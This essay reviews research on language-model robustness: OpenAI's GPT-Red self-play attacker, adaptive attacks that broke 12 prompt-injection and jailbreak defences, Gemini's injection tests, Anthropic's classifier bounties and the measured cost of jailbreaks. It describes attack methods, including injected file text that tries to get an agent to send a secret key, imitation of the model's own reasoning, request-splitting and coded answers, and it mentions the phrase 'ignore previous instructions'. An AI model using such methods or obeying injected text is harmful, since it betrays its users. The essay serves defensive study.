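By 2026, developers were trying to generate varied attacks with software. Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) argued in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* that training on a fixed set of examples leaves a model open to attacks outside that set, which concedes the sceptics' main point. They instead trained a second model as an attacker, so that the set kept changing.

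OpenAI has pursued the idea on the largest scale. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model that OpenAI trained to attack other models, mainly by prompt injection. Its first author, Eric Wallace, also led the 20-round experiment. According to OpenAI's announcement, also titled *GPT‑Red* (2026), the company built the model because exercises with human testers yield valuable attacks, but not in the volume or variety that training needs.

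GPT-Red learned through self-play, in which an attacker and its defenders train at the same time. Both sides use reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which a model acts, receives a score, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. Each pass through the algorithm has seven steps:

1. The system selects a task and a defender. For example, a user has asked an agent to find customer feedback in a company's files.
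2. It selects a place for the attack, such as the text of one file or email, and a goal for the attacker, such as getting the agent to send a secret key to an outside address. The attacker also receives some information about the task, such as the user's latest message.
3. The attacker drafts an attack, tries it on the defender, reads what happened and revises the draft. When it is satisfied, it submits a final version, and the system discards the trial runs.
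4. The system checks that the attack is legitimate, for instance that it changes only the text an outsider could have changed. An invalid attack scores zero.
5. The system inserts the final attack in the chosen place, and the defender carries on with its task from that point.
6. Both sides receive a score. The attacker scores by achieving its goal, and the defender by resisting the attack and completing the user's task.
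7. Training updates both models on the results, and the process starts again.

The check in the fourth step stops the attacker from winning by cheating, which would teach the defender nothing useful. The scoring in the sixth step discourages over-refusal, because a defender that abandons every suspicious task completes none of them.

OpenAI gave GPT-Red roughly as much computing power as the reinforcement-learning stage of its recent production models. Early in training, the attacker used crude orders to ignore previous instructions. Later it wrote text that imitated the defender's private reasoning, and the defender treated that text as its own. In a smaller self-play run, the attacker's success rate repeatedly fell as the defender learned to resist one strategy and recovered when the attacker found another.

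That pattern could also appear if the two models were cycling through the same strategies without lasting improvement. To check, Wallace and colleagues saved copies of the attacker and the defender at different points in training and matched them against each other. Later attackers were almost always better than earlier ones at breaking every copy of the defender, including the early copies. The attacker had therefore kept its old skills. This result doesn't show whether the defender kept its protection against earlier attacks, and losing that protection is what would put users at risk.

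### Comparing attackers as sources of training data

Training an attacker is expensive, and a developer could instead prompt an existing model to write attacks. Wallace and colleagues compared the alternatives in a smaller experiment, using tasks from *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026). This OpenAI training set teaches models the "instruction hierarchy", the rule that a model should obey a developer over a user and a user over a web page. In a typical task, a high-priority message tells the defender never to reveal a PIN, and the attacker writes a lower-priority message to get the defender to reveal it. A short program checks whether the defender disobeyed the high-priority message, so there is no human or model grader to mislead.

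The defender, a smaller model from the GPT-5 series, trained against one of three attackers. The first was frozen, meaning it never learned, and wrote attacks when prompted. The second was also frozen but had a tool for trying drafts on the defender and improving them. The third trained through self-play. The researchers then used held-out tests to measure how well each defender resisted direct prompt injections, which arrive in the conversation itself. The defender trained against the self-play attacker improved fastest and finished the most robust.

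This comparison adds to the 2021 experiment by varying the attacker's training while the target always learned. In the 2021 experiment, the target was either fixed or retrained, while the human testers could learn from experience in every condition. Together, the results suggest that the variety is greatest when both sides keep changing.

It is less clear how far this carries over to other attackers, because five of the paper's six benchmarks for direct prompt injection originated at OpenAI. Four of these consist of attacks from other trained attackers, and the fifth mixes attacks from self-play with attacks from simpler automated methods. The sixth benchmark, TensorTrust, comes from an online game. A defender trained against a self-play attacker has an advantage on tests written largely by similar attackers, since even attacks that are new to it may not be very different from those it trained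 on.

Guo and colleagues provide better evidence on this point, even though they used the weaker method. They trained GPT-5-Mini against a frozen attacker that could test draft attacks on the model. The attacks still became harder over time because the model they were tested on kept improving. Human testers then attacked the original and trained models, adapting as they went. The original model broke its rules on 36.2% of prompts and the trained one on 11.8%, a relative fall of 67%. Since no failure rate can fall by more than 100%, the generalisation ratio must be at least 0.67 if these attacks count as unseen, whereas a sceptic would have expected a ratio close to 0.

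Refusing more often doesn't seem to explain the result. The model's score on harmless password requests from TensorTrust barely changed, from 0.91 to 0.90, although its score on a measure of user preference fell from 0.46 to 0.40.

The training also carried over to jailbreaks, which Guo and colleagues had left out of the training tasks because a simple program can't grade them reliably. The tasks involved PINs, banned words and output formats. Yet with a safety policy in the system prompt, the training reduced the share of unsafe responses from 6.6% to 0.7%. This is probably the best single result for the optimistic view. The 20-round experiment found no such transfer to new material.

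It may also be an unusually favourable case. The single rule "obey the higher-ranking instruction" covers a great many attacks, whatever they look like, so a model has something general to learn. When a user makes a dangerous request under a plausible pretext, the model has to judge what the answer could be used for, and there may be no equally simple rule for doing so.

### When the attacker repeats itself

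One objection to self-play is that it replaces a crowd of testers, who bring different ideas, with a single model. If that model is rewarded only for succeeding, it may settle on the first strategy that works well and repeat it. The defender would then learn to resist only that strategy, and a large amount of computation would have produced the equivalent of one patch.

Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft observed something close to this in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, where they trained an attacker and a defender in alternation. The attacker made several attempts at each goal, and training reinforced those that scored above the group's average, so a strategy with a small lead tends to displace the others. The attacks became less varied as training went on, and two recent techniques for preventing this didn't solve the problem. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that the loss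 of variety may leave the defender less robust to unfamiliar attacks. Their defenders still reached competitive safety scores on standard benchmarks, so a good score there doesn't show that the training attacks were varied.

The GPT-Red researchers ran into the same difficulty. In preliminary experiments with only one defender, the attacker often collapsed onto a narrow class of strategies. An attacker trained against a defender that didn't learn became good at breaking that defender, but it did worse against others and was more likely to collapse.

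Their solution was to train the attacker against many defenders at once, including some that were highly robust to different types of attack. If no single trick works on all of them, the attacker scores best by probing each one for its particular weakness. Kiela and colleagues had similarly recommended using several target models in 2021.

To see whether it worked, Wallace and colleagues trained an attacker against nine frozen defenders. They then tried the attacks it found for each defender on the other eight. These often failed, so the attacker had adapted to its targets rather than relying on one universal trick.

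This answers the objection in its simplest form, but an attacker with exactly one trick for each defender would produce the same result. Nine tricks would cover more than one, but far from everything people might try. Wallace and colleagues report that GPT-Red's attacks vary widely even within a single task, but they base this on reading examples, not on a measurement. A more direct test would be to train two new defenders, one on attacks from an attacker that had faced a single opponent and the other on attacks from one that had faced many, and then compare them on attack families that neither attacker had used. If the second defender did clearly better, the variety would have made it more robust.

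OpenAI then trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks, and the model resisted more than half of the attacks in every held-out group and 89% in the best one. However varied the training attacks were, they came from tasks, insertion points and goals that OpenAI had chosen. Self-play can push an attacker to search thoroughly within those limits, but people still have to set them. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-Red has had less training on images, attacks that unfold over several messages, and jailbreaks, and that people may think of whole classes of attack that it doesn't try.

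## The view that only adaptive attackers can show robustness

Many people in computer security think that even held-out attacks are too easy a test. Most of these attacks are fixed texts written to beat a different model, whereas a real attacker studies the target and revises attacks that fail. These critics accept that a defence is robust only after capable attackers who know how it works have adapted to it and still failed.

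### The strongest attacker, not the average one

Kerckhoffs's principle is that a system's security shouldn't depend on keeping its design secret. It is named after Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote about military ciphers in 1883. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) applies the principle to language models and argues that a defence should be tested against the strongest possible attacker, one who knows the design and has plenty of computing power.

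Suppose the film bot resists 99 of 100 published tricks. A visitor who picks one of them at random gets a spoiler 1% of the time, but a visitor who finds out which trick still works gets a spoiler every time. Averaging the results over all the published tricks measures only the first visitor's success rate.

In the security view, a model's robustness depends on the highest success rate that any attack open to the attacker could achieve. A tester can try only some of those attacks, so the highest rate the tester finds is a lower bound on the true maximum, and a better search can only raise that bound. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, point out that an upper bound requires a mathematical proof that no attack does better. Nobody can yet produce such proofs for large language models. Testers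 can therefore prove that a model has a weakness by finding an attack that works, but if their attacks fail, they have shown only that they didn't find one.

### What happened to image classifiers

Much of this view comes from research on image classifiers, which are programs that label pictures. By 2014, researchers knew that tiny, calculated changes to a picture could make a classifier mislabel it. The problem was much simpler than jailbreaking. Typically, the attacker could change each pixel by at most 8 steps on a 255-step scale, and the attack succeeded if the label was wrong.

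Even so, most of the defences failed. Schwinn and colleagues report that adaptive attacks got past more than 50 defences published at leading machine-learning venues, often using methods that already existed when the defences came out.

Programs that attack image models follow the gradient, a calculation of how each small change to the input would affect the model's output. Many defences made the gradient unreliable, for example by adding random steps, so the attacks failed and the models looked robust. The attacks worked again once attackers averaged over the randomness, or replaced the component that disrupted the gradient with a smooth approximation, because the defences had left the underlying weakness in place.

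Nasr and colleagues think research on language models has since gone backwards. Many developers test their defences by replaying a fixed collection of old jailbreaks. Others run a general-purpose attack program without adapting it to the defence, often with little computing power.

### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

To show how much this matters, the team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences. Most of them had originally reported success rates near zero. All the attacks followed the same loop:

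1. Propose one or more candidate attacks.
2. Score them by trying them on the defended system.
3. Select the most promising.
4. Update the way new candidates are produced, and start again.

Four kinds of attacker used this loop. A gradient-based attacker calculates which changes of wording would make the forbidden answer more likely. Nasr and colleagues consider this unreliable for text and used it against only one defence. Their reinforcement-learning attacker was a language model that ran 32 sessions per case, with five rounds in each to improve an attack. In the search attack, one language model rewrote promising earlier attempts and another scored the results from 1 to 10, with a limit of 800 queries per scenario. The human attackers were more than 500 entrants in a competition with $20,000 in prizes, who together broke every scenario, including those the search attack had failed to break.

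The team tested most of the prompt-injection defences on AgentDojo, a simulated environment where an agent handles email, travel bookings and workplace chat. The table shows the share of attack goals achieved on two models from 2025. "Static" means one fixed attack template from AgentDojo.

| Defence | How it works | Gemini 2.5 Pro, static → search | GPT-5 Mini, static → search |
|---|---|---|---|
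| None | | 30% → 100% | 0% → 75% |
| Spotlighting | Uses markers to separate trusted from untrusted text | 28% → 99% | 0% → 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | 21% → 95% | 0% → 69% |
| Protect AI | Filter | 15% → 90% | 0% → 81% |
| PromptGuard | Filter | 26% → 94% | 0% → 75% |
| PIGuard | Filter | 0% → 71% | 0% → 49% |
| Model Armor | Filter | 28% → 90% | 0% → 56% |
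| MELON | Reruns the agent without the user's request and looks for repeated actions | 0% → 89% | 0% → 71% |

Spotlighting showed the widest gap between static and search attacks when the team combined it with MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection. The static attack succeeded 1% of the time and the search attack 99%. MetaSecAlign's developers had reported a 2% success rate for AgentDojo's static attacks, but the search attack succeeded 96% of the time.

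The other four defences did no better. The reinforcement-learning attacker achieved 98% of its goals against RPO, a system prompt optimised to block jailbreaks, and 100% against Circuit Breakers, which trains a model to interrupt its own harmful answers. It succeeded in every case the team tried against StruQ, which trains a model to keep instructions and data apart. It made the model perform the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy against Data Sentinel, which uses a hidden test phrase to detect injections.

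These comparisons are somewhat unfair to the defences. The static template got one attempt per scenario and the search got up to 800, and repetition alone raises ASR per goal. Even with no defence, the search raised the rate on Gemini from 30% to 100%. Comparing each defence with the undefended model under the same attack is more informative. MELON cut the static rate from 30% to zero, but it cut the search rate only from 100% to 89%. When the search beat MELON on Gemini, it needed a median of 20 queries, far below the limit of 800.

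Knowing MELON's design also helped the attacker. On another model, Llama 3.3 70B, the search achieved 76% of its goals without any information about MELON and 95% when it had the paper and the code. With these, it could write instructions that took effect only in the run with the real user's request.

### Why training on fixed attacks failed

Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign all involve training on adversarial examples, so they test the optimists' hope that a model will generalise from enough such examples. MetaSecAlign is the most useful case because it is built from Llama 3.3 70B, which Nasr and colleagues also tested. The static attack's success rate was 35% against the original model and 5% against MetaSecAlign, a relative fall of 86%. The search attack's success rate fell only from 100% to 96%, a relative fall of 4%. If we treat the static template as a known attack and the search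 as an unseen one, the generalisation ratio is about 0.05, close to what the sceptics would predict.

Developers trained these defences on examples prepared in advance, partly with simple rules. In most machine learning, a model that learns only part of the pattern still gets some test cases right, because they resemble the training cases. But an attacker has good reason to look for inputs unlike the training cases. Against these defences, the reinforcement-learning attacker mostly imitated messages from the system itself, a tactic the training hadn't covered well enough.

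Nasr and colleagues don't conclude that adversarial training is useless. It made image models meaningfully robust when developers computed new attacks against the current model at every training step, though only against the kind of attack they had optimised, such as small pixel changes.

The self-play behind GPT-Red applies much the same idea to language models. The optimists and the security researchers therefore largely agree about how to train, but they disagree about what would show that the training had worked. By the security researchers' standard, the best evidence from OpenAI is the IH-Challenge experiment, in which human testers adapted to each model and their success rate still fell by two thirds.

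### How large the gap is for agents

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap between static and adaptive attacks on two small models, with and without seven defences. For each defence, it compared the highest attack success rate (ASR) among static attacks with the highest rate among six adaptive attacks. On Qwen3-4B, the average was 21.7% for static attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. On Llama 3.1 8B, the gap was 11.5 percentage points, and the average gap across the two models was 15.8 points.

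Because adaptive attacks are resource-intensive, the team ran them on only 40 cases, compared with 420 for the static attacks. The team chose those 40 because the undefended model was already vulnerable in them, which probably inflates the gap between adaptive and static results.

On undefended Qwen3-4B, the static attacks succeeded 33.3% of the time on average and the adaptive ones 32.1%, so the adaptive attacks weren't stronger in general, even on the vulnerable cases. But with the PIGuard filter in place, the static attacks succeeded 3.3% of the time and the adaptive ones 33.8%. Neither the choice of cases nor the general strength of the attacks explains that difference. The filter blocked familiar wordings but gave no protection against attacks that could change their wording.

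He et al. tried to remedy this by training on adaptive attacks, adding attacks from a reinforcement-learning attacker to a set of static training examples. The generated attacks clustered around two templates, similar to the loss of variety in Microsoft's attacker in the experiments by Bullwinkel et al. After training, the success rate of one unseen family of attacks rose from 25.7% to 30.7%.

The team presents this as a failure to generalise, although their averages show some improvement on unseen attacks. Across the five unseen static families, the rate fell from 33.3% to 19.6%, and under a search attack modelled on the one Nasr's team used, it fell from 57.5% to 40.0%. Averaging hides the fact that narrow training helped the model resist some new attacks but made it more vulnerable to others.

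To widen the coverage, they rewarded the attacker for strategies not covered by its earlier attacks. A language model described the strategy behind each attack, and a program checked how well a running dictionary of strategies accounted for it. The search attack succeeded in 20 of the 40 cases against a model trained only on static attacks, and in 7 against a model trained on the more varied attacks. When the team also trained the model to check whether each action followed from the user's request, the search attack succeeded in 3.

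This is encouraging for the optimists because it shows that training on adaptive attacks can produce resistance to such attacks. But the test covered only 40 cases, and the defence's designers carried out the attacks themselves. The 12 defences that Nasr's team broke had also given their developers good results at first.

### Google's tests of Gemini

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives a developer's account of the same problem. In one of Google DeepMind's tests, a user has mentioned a passport number earlier in a conversation and asks Gemini to summarise a calendar invitation. The attacker wrote the invitation, and succeeds if Gemini copies the number into the shared event. The attacker doesn't know the number or the conversation, so one message has to work in many conversations. The ASR here is the share of held-out conversations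 in which the attacker's best message succeeds.

Shi and colleagues first tried eight defences on Gemini 2.0 against three attack programs, 24 combinations in all. In each, they compared attacks developed against the undefended model with adaptive attacks, which were developed against the defended one. The adaptive attack did as well or better in 16 combinations and worse in the other eight. They suspect that a defence can hide the signal the attack program needs without removing the weakness, a problem that also misled researchers working on images. Testers therefore need to run both kinds of attack and report whichever does more damage.

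Google then trained Gemini 2.5 on thousands of successful attacks from its own programs, paired with safe responses. Three of these programs also appear in the test results. TAP uses a language model to grow a tree of rewrites and prune the weak ones. Actor-Critic uses one model to propose attacks and another to suggest improvements. Beam Search adds random text and keeps whatever helps.

| Test | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
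|---|---|---|
| Old attacks, replayed | 92% | 18% |
| Email, TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Email, Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Email, Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar, TAP | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar, Actor-Critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar, Beam Search | 98.6% | 0% |

On the replayed attacks, the success rate fell by 80% in relative terms. Averaged over the six adaptive tests, it fell from 89% to 42%, a real but smaller improvement of 53%. For TAP in the calendar scenario, it fell by only 5%, to 94.6%. An optimist can point to the average, and to the fact that the calendar tool wasn't used in training, but a security researcher would look at the 94.6%, because an attacker can use TAP and ignore the other two attacks.

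That 94.6% is more worrying because Google had used the same three programs, including TAP, to generate the training data. Shi and colleagues say they can't quantify any protection against other kinds of attack. But the comparison may understate what the training achieved, because Gemini 2.5 was more capable than its predecessor, and the team had found that models that follow instructions better are sometimes easier to attack.

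Gemini 2.5 did resist TAP when the team added a warning at the end of the prompt not to reveal private information. TAP's success rate in the calendar scenario dropped to 6.2%, compared with 10.8% against Gemini 2.0 with the same warning. However, the warning could also stop the model from sharing information when the user wants it to, and the team thinks it may not work against attacks with several steps.

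### Deciding what counts as success

The comparison with image classifiers is limited because a wrong label is easy to recognise, whereas somebody has to judge whether a chatbot's answer is harmful, and graders are often unreliable. It also isn't always clear what counts as an attack. Rando and colleagues give the example of a user who asks a model to repeat harmful text that the user supplied, which reveals no meaningful new weakness. If people can't agree on which attacks are fair or which answers are failures, "the strongest attacker" has no definite meaning.

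This objection is a good one for some jailbreak tests but much weaker for prompt-injection tests. In AgentDojo and in Google's tests, a program can check whether the agent took the action the attacker wanted. For jailbreaks, Schwinn and colleagues propose simpler targets, such as a model trained to withhold a key unless it receives a particular hidden input. The tester then knows that a successful attack exists and can measure how well different methods find it. They admit that simple tasks can miss real dangers. People have broken leading models just by rewording requests in ways that automated attacks had overlooked.

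### Attackers of different skill

The result of an adaptive test also depends on who runs it. MetaSecAlign failed on 96% of goals when Nasr's team attacked it, but the six adaptive attacks that He and colleagues used on their Qwen3-4B version had an average success rate of 12.5%. The models and the attacks both differed, so neither figure is a fixed property of the defence.

An adaptive attack can still be too weak to show whether a defense is robust. JBShield's developers tested their jailbreak detector with attacks adapted to its design and reported a success rate of 0%. In *Revisiting JBShield*, Derya and Sunar (2026) adapted an attack more carefully and achieved an average success rate of 46.2%. They then built a replacement, attacked it with full knowledge of its design, and succeeded no more than 7% of the time, using 13 times as much computation. Since JBShield also did well in its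 developers' own tests, it would be reasonable to wait for independent attacks on the replacement before relying on this result.

An attacker can sometimes succeed just by repeating the same attack. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, studied defences meant to keep working after an attacker retrains a model on harmful material. They repeated one of the original attacks five times, randomly reordering the training examples each time. In some settings, the worst of the five runs left the model almost as harmful as one without the defence.

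Defenders of adaptive testing can accept all this, because a weak attacker errs in a predictable direction, making the model look safer than it is. They can treat the result as a lower bound on the model's vulnerability, which a better attacker would raise. The remedy is to have outsiders attack the defence and to publish what they knew and how hard they tried.

Finding such outsiders may be difficult. In February 2025, Schwinn and colleagues predicted that language model defences were unlikely to be broken one after another, as defences for image models had been, because attacking language models takes so many resources that few researchers would try. Nasr's team broke 12 defences that October, but it had members at three of the largest AI companies.

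### When every defence fails

The most serious objection is that an attacker with no budget limit may beat every defence, in which case the test does little to help a developer choose between two filters. Schwinn and colleagues say that unconstrained attackers can typically get past any defence, so tests that use them are better as sanity checks than as realistic models of a threat.

The results from Nasr's team partly support this. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the search rate is at least 89% in seven of the table's eight rows. The exception, PIGuard, also cut the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 74% to 39%. On GPT-5 Mini, however, the search rates range from 47% to 81%. The static rate is 0% in every row, even without a defence, so on that model the static test is the one that can't be used to rank defences.

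This ranking exists only because the search stopped at 800 queries. Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger budget would break GPT-5 Mini too, and they say they weren't trying to measure how hard each defence is to break. They accept defences that rely on attacks needing a lot of computation, but only if the amount is beyond current technology, as it is in good cryptography. They don't accept a defence that a cluster of ordinary hardware can break within 24 hours.

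That is a very high standard, and a model that falls well short of it may still be much safer than its predecessor. Rando and colleagues accepted in 2025 that newer models may be harder to attack on average, but wrote that the worst case had barely improved. They worry about the worst case because a single successful attack matters more as models become more capable. This argument is convincing for help with a biological weapon, where one detailed answer could be enough, but less so for film spoilers.

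Qi and colleagues suggest specifying exactly what the attacker may do, so that tests can use a determined attacker and their results can still be compared. Their example is the TL-15 rating for safes, which certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes, but not that it can't be opened.

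## The view that attack cost and speed of repair matter most

Many people who run language models as a service expect that somebody will always find another jailbreak, so they try to make the search take more time and effort and to patch each one soon after it appears. Similarly, a safe that takes 15 minutes to crack is worth buying if a guard checks it every ten. On this view, a system can become safer even if every repair is narrow and the generalisation ratio stays at 0.

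### The comparison with ordinary software

Software companies have worked like this for decades. A web browser always contains undiscovered flaws. Researchers report some of them, the company issues patches, and nobody expects a patch to fix unrelated flaws. OpenAI took the same position when it released GPT-5.6 in July 2026. Forlini and Kahn (2026), in *U.K. agency finds 'universal jailbreaks'*, quote the company as saying that "there is no such thing as perfect security". OpenAI said it relied on several layers of safeguards, continuous monitoring and "rapid remediation" of any jailbreaks discovered.

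Narrow repairs could help even if each one closes a single jailbreak and leaves the next just as easy to find. Suppose an attacker needs *D* days to find a jailbreak, and the developer closes it *R* days after the attacker starts using it. The attacker then starts looking for another. In the long run, the attacker has a working jailbreak for *R* / (*D* + *R*) of the time. To use invented numbers, if the search takes one day and the repair takes 30, that is 97% of the time. If the search takes ten days and the repair takes one, it is 9%.

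The calculation works only if the developer hears about the jailbreak. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026) that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but that researchers have no safe and reliable way to tell them. Software security solved this problem long ago with agreed procedures for reporting flaws.

It also has a standard scoring system, CVSS, which helps companies decide which flaws to fix first. In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed something similar for jailbreaks. According to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026), the proposed system grades a jailbreak by what it enables an attacker to do, how widely it works and how easy it is to use.

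### Training a filter on one example

How much a quick repair achieves depends on how many similar attacks it also stops. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, measured this for several kinds of patch. Their most effective method works as follows:

1. The developer notices a successful jailbreak.
2. A language model summarises the strategy behind it and writes imitations aimed at other forbidden requests, about 1,000 for each strategy.
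3. The developer trains an input filter on the original, the imitations and a collection of harmless requests.
4. The developer adjusts the filter's threshold so that it refuses about as many harmless requests as before.

The team tried this with six jailbreak strategies on three models, giving the filter one example of each strategy. When they reused the same strategies with different forbidden requests, the attack success rate was 99.6% lower on average than before the repair. The team then altered the strategies. For example, one strategy had disguised requests with a simple letter-substitution cipher or numeric character codes, and the altered version used Morse code. The success rate of the altered attacks fell by 93.6%. If we treat these as the unseen attacks, the generalisation ratio is 0.94.

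For another patch, a language model wrote text patterns for the system to block. After one example of each strategy, these patterns cut the success rate on the same strategies more than 15-fold, but they lost much more of their effect on the altered attacks than the trained filter did. Averaged over the same and altered attacks, 12% got past the trained filter when the team left out the imitations, and about 1.3% when it included them.

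The ratio of 0.94 is weaker evidence for the optimists than it looks, because Morse code is closely related to the ciphers the filter had trained on. Peng and colleagues also chose the alterations in advance, whereas attackers like those on Nasr's team would have studied the retrained filter for gaps. Peng's team acknowledges that people who know how the method works may be able to design attacks around it. Still, it's enough for an operator if the filter stops small variations on an old attack, even if some new attacks get through.

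### Anthropic's filters

Rapid response starts after an attack. Anthropic has also tried to make the first attack harder by using filters, which *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes. The "constitution" lists in plain language what the filters should block, such as purifying restricted chemicals, and what they should allow, such as explaining high-school chemistry.

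A language model that hasn't learned to refuse writes questions and answers for each category. Software then translates and paraphrases them and puts them into known kinds of jailbreak. Another language model writes further attacks. Anthropic trains two filters on the results. One checks what the user sends, and the other checks the model's answer as it appears and can cut it off. If a new danger appears, the company can edit the list of categories and generate new training data.

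The filters are mainly meant to stop universal jailbreaks, strategies that work on most forbidden requests in a subject area. An untrained person who wanted to make a weapon would need reliable answers to many questions. If the process has ten steps, and the attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer about each, the chance of getting all ten is 0.6%. Sharma and colleagues make a similar calculation, taking the 60% from their most successful tester. The calculation treats the steps as independent and leaves out the possibility that the attacker will find the missing answers elsewhere.

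To test a prototype, Anthropic invited 405 people to a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for the flaws they find. It offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 people actively participated, spending more than 3,000 hours by Anthropic's estimate. They submitted 113 reports and earned $95,000. No report contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unprotected model gives.

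However, the prototype refused about 44% of the ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chat site, so the company couldn't have released it. A more practical version, which covered chemical weapons, raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%. It blocked more than 95% of a set of automatically generated jailbreaks, compared with 14% for the model alone. The test included attacks that Anthropic had kept out of training, but the bounty hunters never attacked this version. The thousands of hours they spent attacking the prototype are therefore weak evidence about the robustness of a filter that customers would tolerate.

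### What later bounties found

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes later bounties in which people did attack more practical filters. Participants found four universal jailbreaks in one such system, after an average of 27 hours by their own account. Some attacks scattered pieces of a forbidden request through harmless text. Others got the model to answer in coded language, which the output filter couldn't identify as dangerous because it had no access to the question.

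Besides training on these examples, Anthropic redesigned the system around an "exchange" filter, which evaluates the answer together with the question. It then reduced the compute required by running a quick check on all traffic and sending only suspicious conversations to a larger filter. In the newest version, the quick check is a probe that uses the model's internal activity, which adds almost no compute because the model has already computed that activity.

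| System | Serious vulnerabilities found | Attempts | Universal jailbreaks in the bounty | Computing cost (older system = 100) | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older system | 13 | 695,000 | 4 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange filter | 2 | 226,000 | 1 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage filter | 5 | 569,000 | 0 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Two-stage filter with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

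A serious vulnerability here is an attack that got the model to answer more than five of eight questions, with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

The newest filters need only 3.5% of the older system's computing and refuse one request in 2,000. It's less clear how much more robust they are. Testers found one serious vulnerability in about 1,736 hours. At the older system's rate, they would have found 3.7 on average in the same number of attempts, but one or none about 12% of the time by luck. Testers found 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts across the three newer systems, which is less than half the older rate and better evidence that the redesign helped. But the bounties differed in their questions and payments, so this comparison is only rough.

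Jailbreaks can also make the model less capable. Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 a set of difficult science questions, and it answered 74.2% correctly. When they disguised the questions using two of the attacks that got past the older filters, it answered 32.3% and 49% correctly. An attacker who evades the filter may therefore get worse advice. But the two disguises reduced accuracy by different amounts, so somebody may find another that reduces it less.

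Outsiders can still earn money by finding attacks. In October 2026, Gray Swan relaunched its public contest with $300,000 in prizes for breaking agents built on leading companies' models (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*).

### The price of a jailbreak

Redwood Research, a safety organisation, measured robustness in minutes of work per failure. More recently, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, has recorded how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, compares two models released six months apart. The newer one took 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak for biological misuse. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a member of AISI's staff, describes an increase from 10 minutes to 7 hours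 over six months. AISI's experts still broke every system they tested.

These gains don't extend to everything a model refuses. Davies reports that jailbreaks took five hours for biological misuse but ten minutes for other harmful content, and attributes the gap to companies having worked hard on only a few kinds of request. More capable models weren't much harder to jailbreak, and general ability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance. This fits the operators' view that a company makes a model robust by working on one subject at a time.

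In July 2026, the research nonprofit FAR.AI estimated the cost of an attack in dollars. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes a toolkit of 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly adapted from public sources. The team tried 1,000 random combinations on each model and 500 that experts had put together. It called a jailbreak universal if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one of five subject areas.

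| Model | Universal jailbreaks from 1,000 random combinations | From 500 expert combinations | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

The last two figures come from *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's summary of the work. They are estimated lower bounds on what an attacker would have to spend to produce a universal jailbreak for those models with this toolkit, if the toolkit can produce one at all.

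A more skilled attacker may pay much less. AISI tested GPT-5.6 before its release on 9 July and found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks, often within hours. Forlini and Kahn point out that OpenAI had given the testers privileged access, which probably sped up their work. OpenAI then reproduced the jailbreaks and took steps against them, and FAR.AI ran its tests the following week. The repairs may have made some difference, but FAR.AI also left out every method that revises an attack in response to the target, so the $14,000 is best read as the price for an attacker who doesn't adapt.

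Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* has the newest figures on how often a single jailbreak attempt succeeds, based on test prompts that the company keeps private. In November 2026, attempts to get help with chemical weapons succeeded 1.4% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% of the time against Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 71 on average to succeed once against Astra and about 18 against Neon. A single success is less useful to an attacker than a universal jailbreak, so these rates aren't comparable with AISI's figures in hours.

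### What a longer search means

An expert who has broken many models will probably start with whatever worked last time. If the developer has patched those attacks, finding one that works may take hours instead of minutes, although the model is just as vulnerable as before to a new attack. An operator can fairly answer that criminals have to find the new attack too, so the extra hours still protect people. But once that attack becomes known, the next attacker needs only minutes again, unless the developer has already repaired the model.

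The time also depends on who is searching. AISI's testers presumably became more skilled over the six months, which would have shortened the search on the newer model, so the 40-fold increase may be an underestimate. Comparisons between different groups of testers are less reliable. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, says there is no agreed way to compare safeguards across models.

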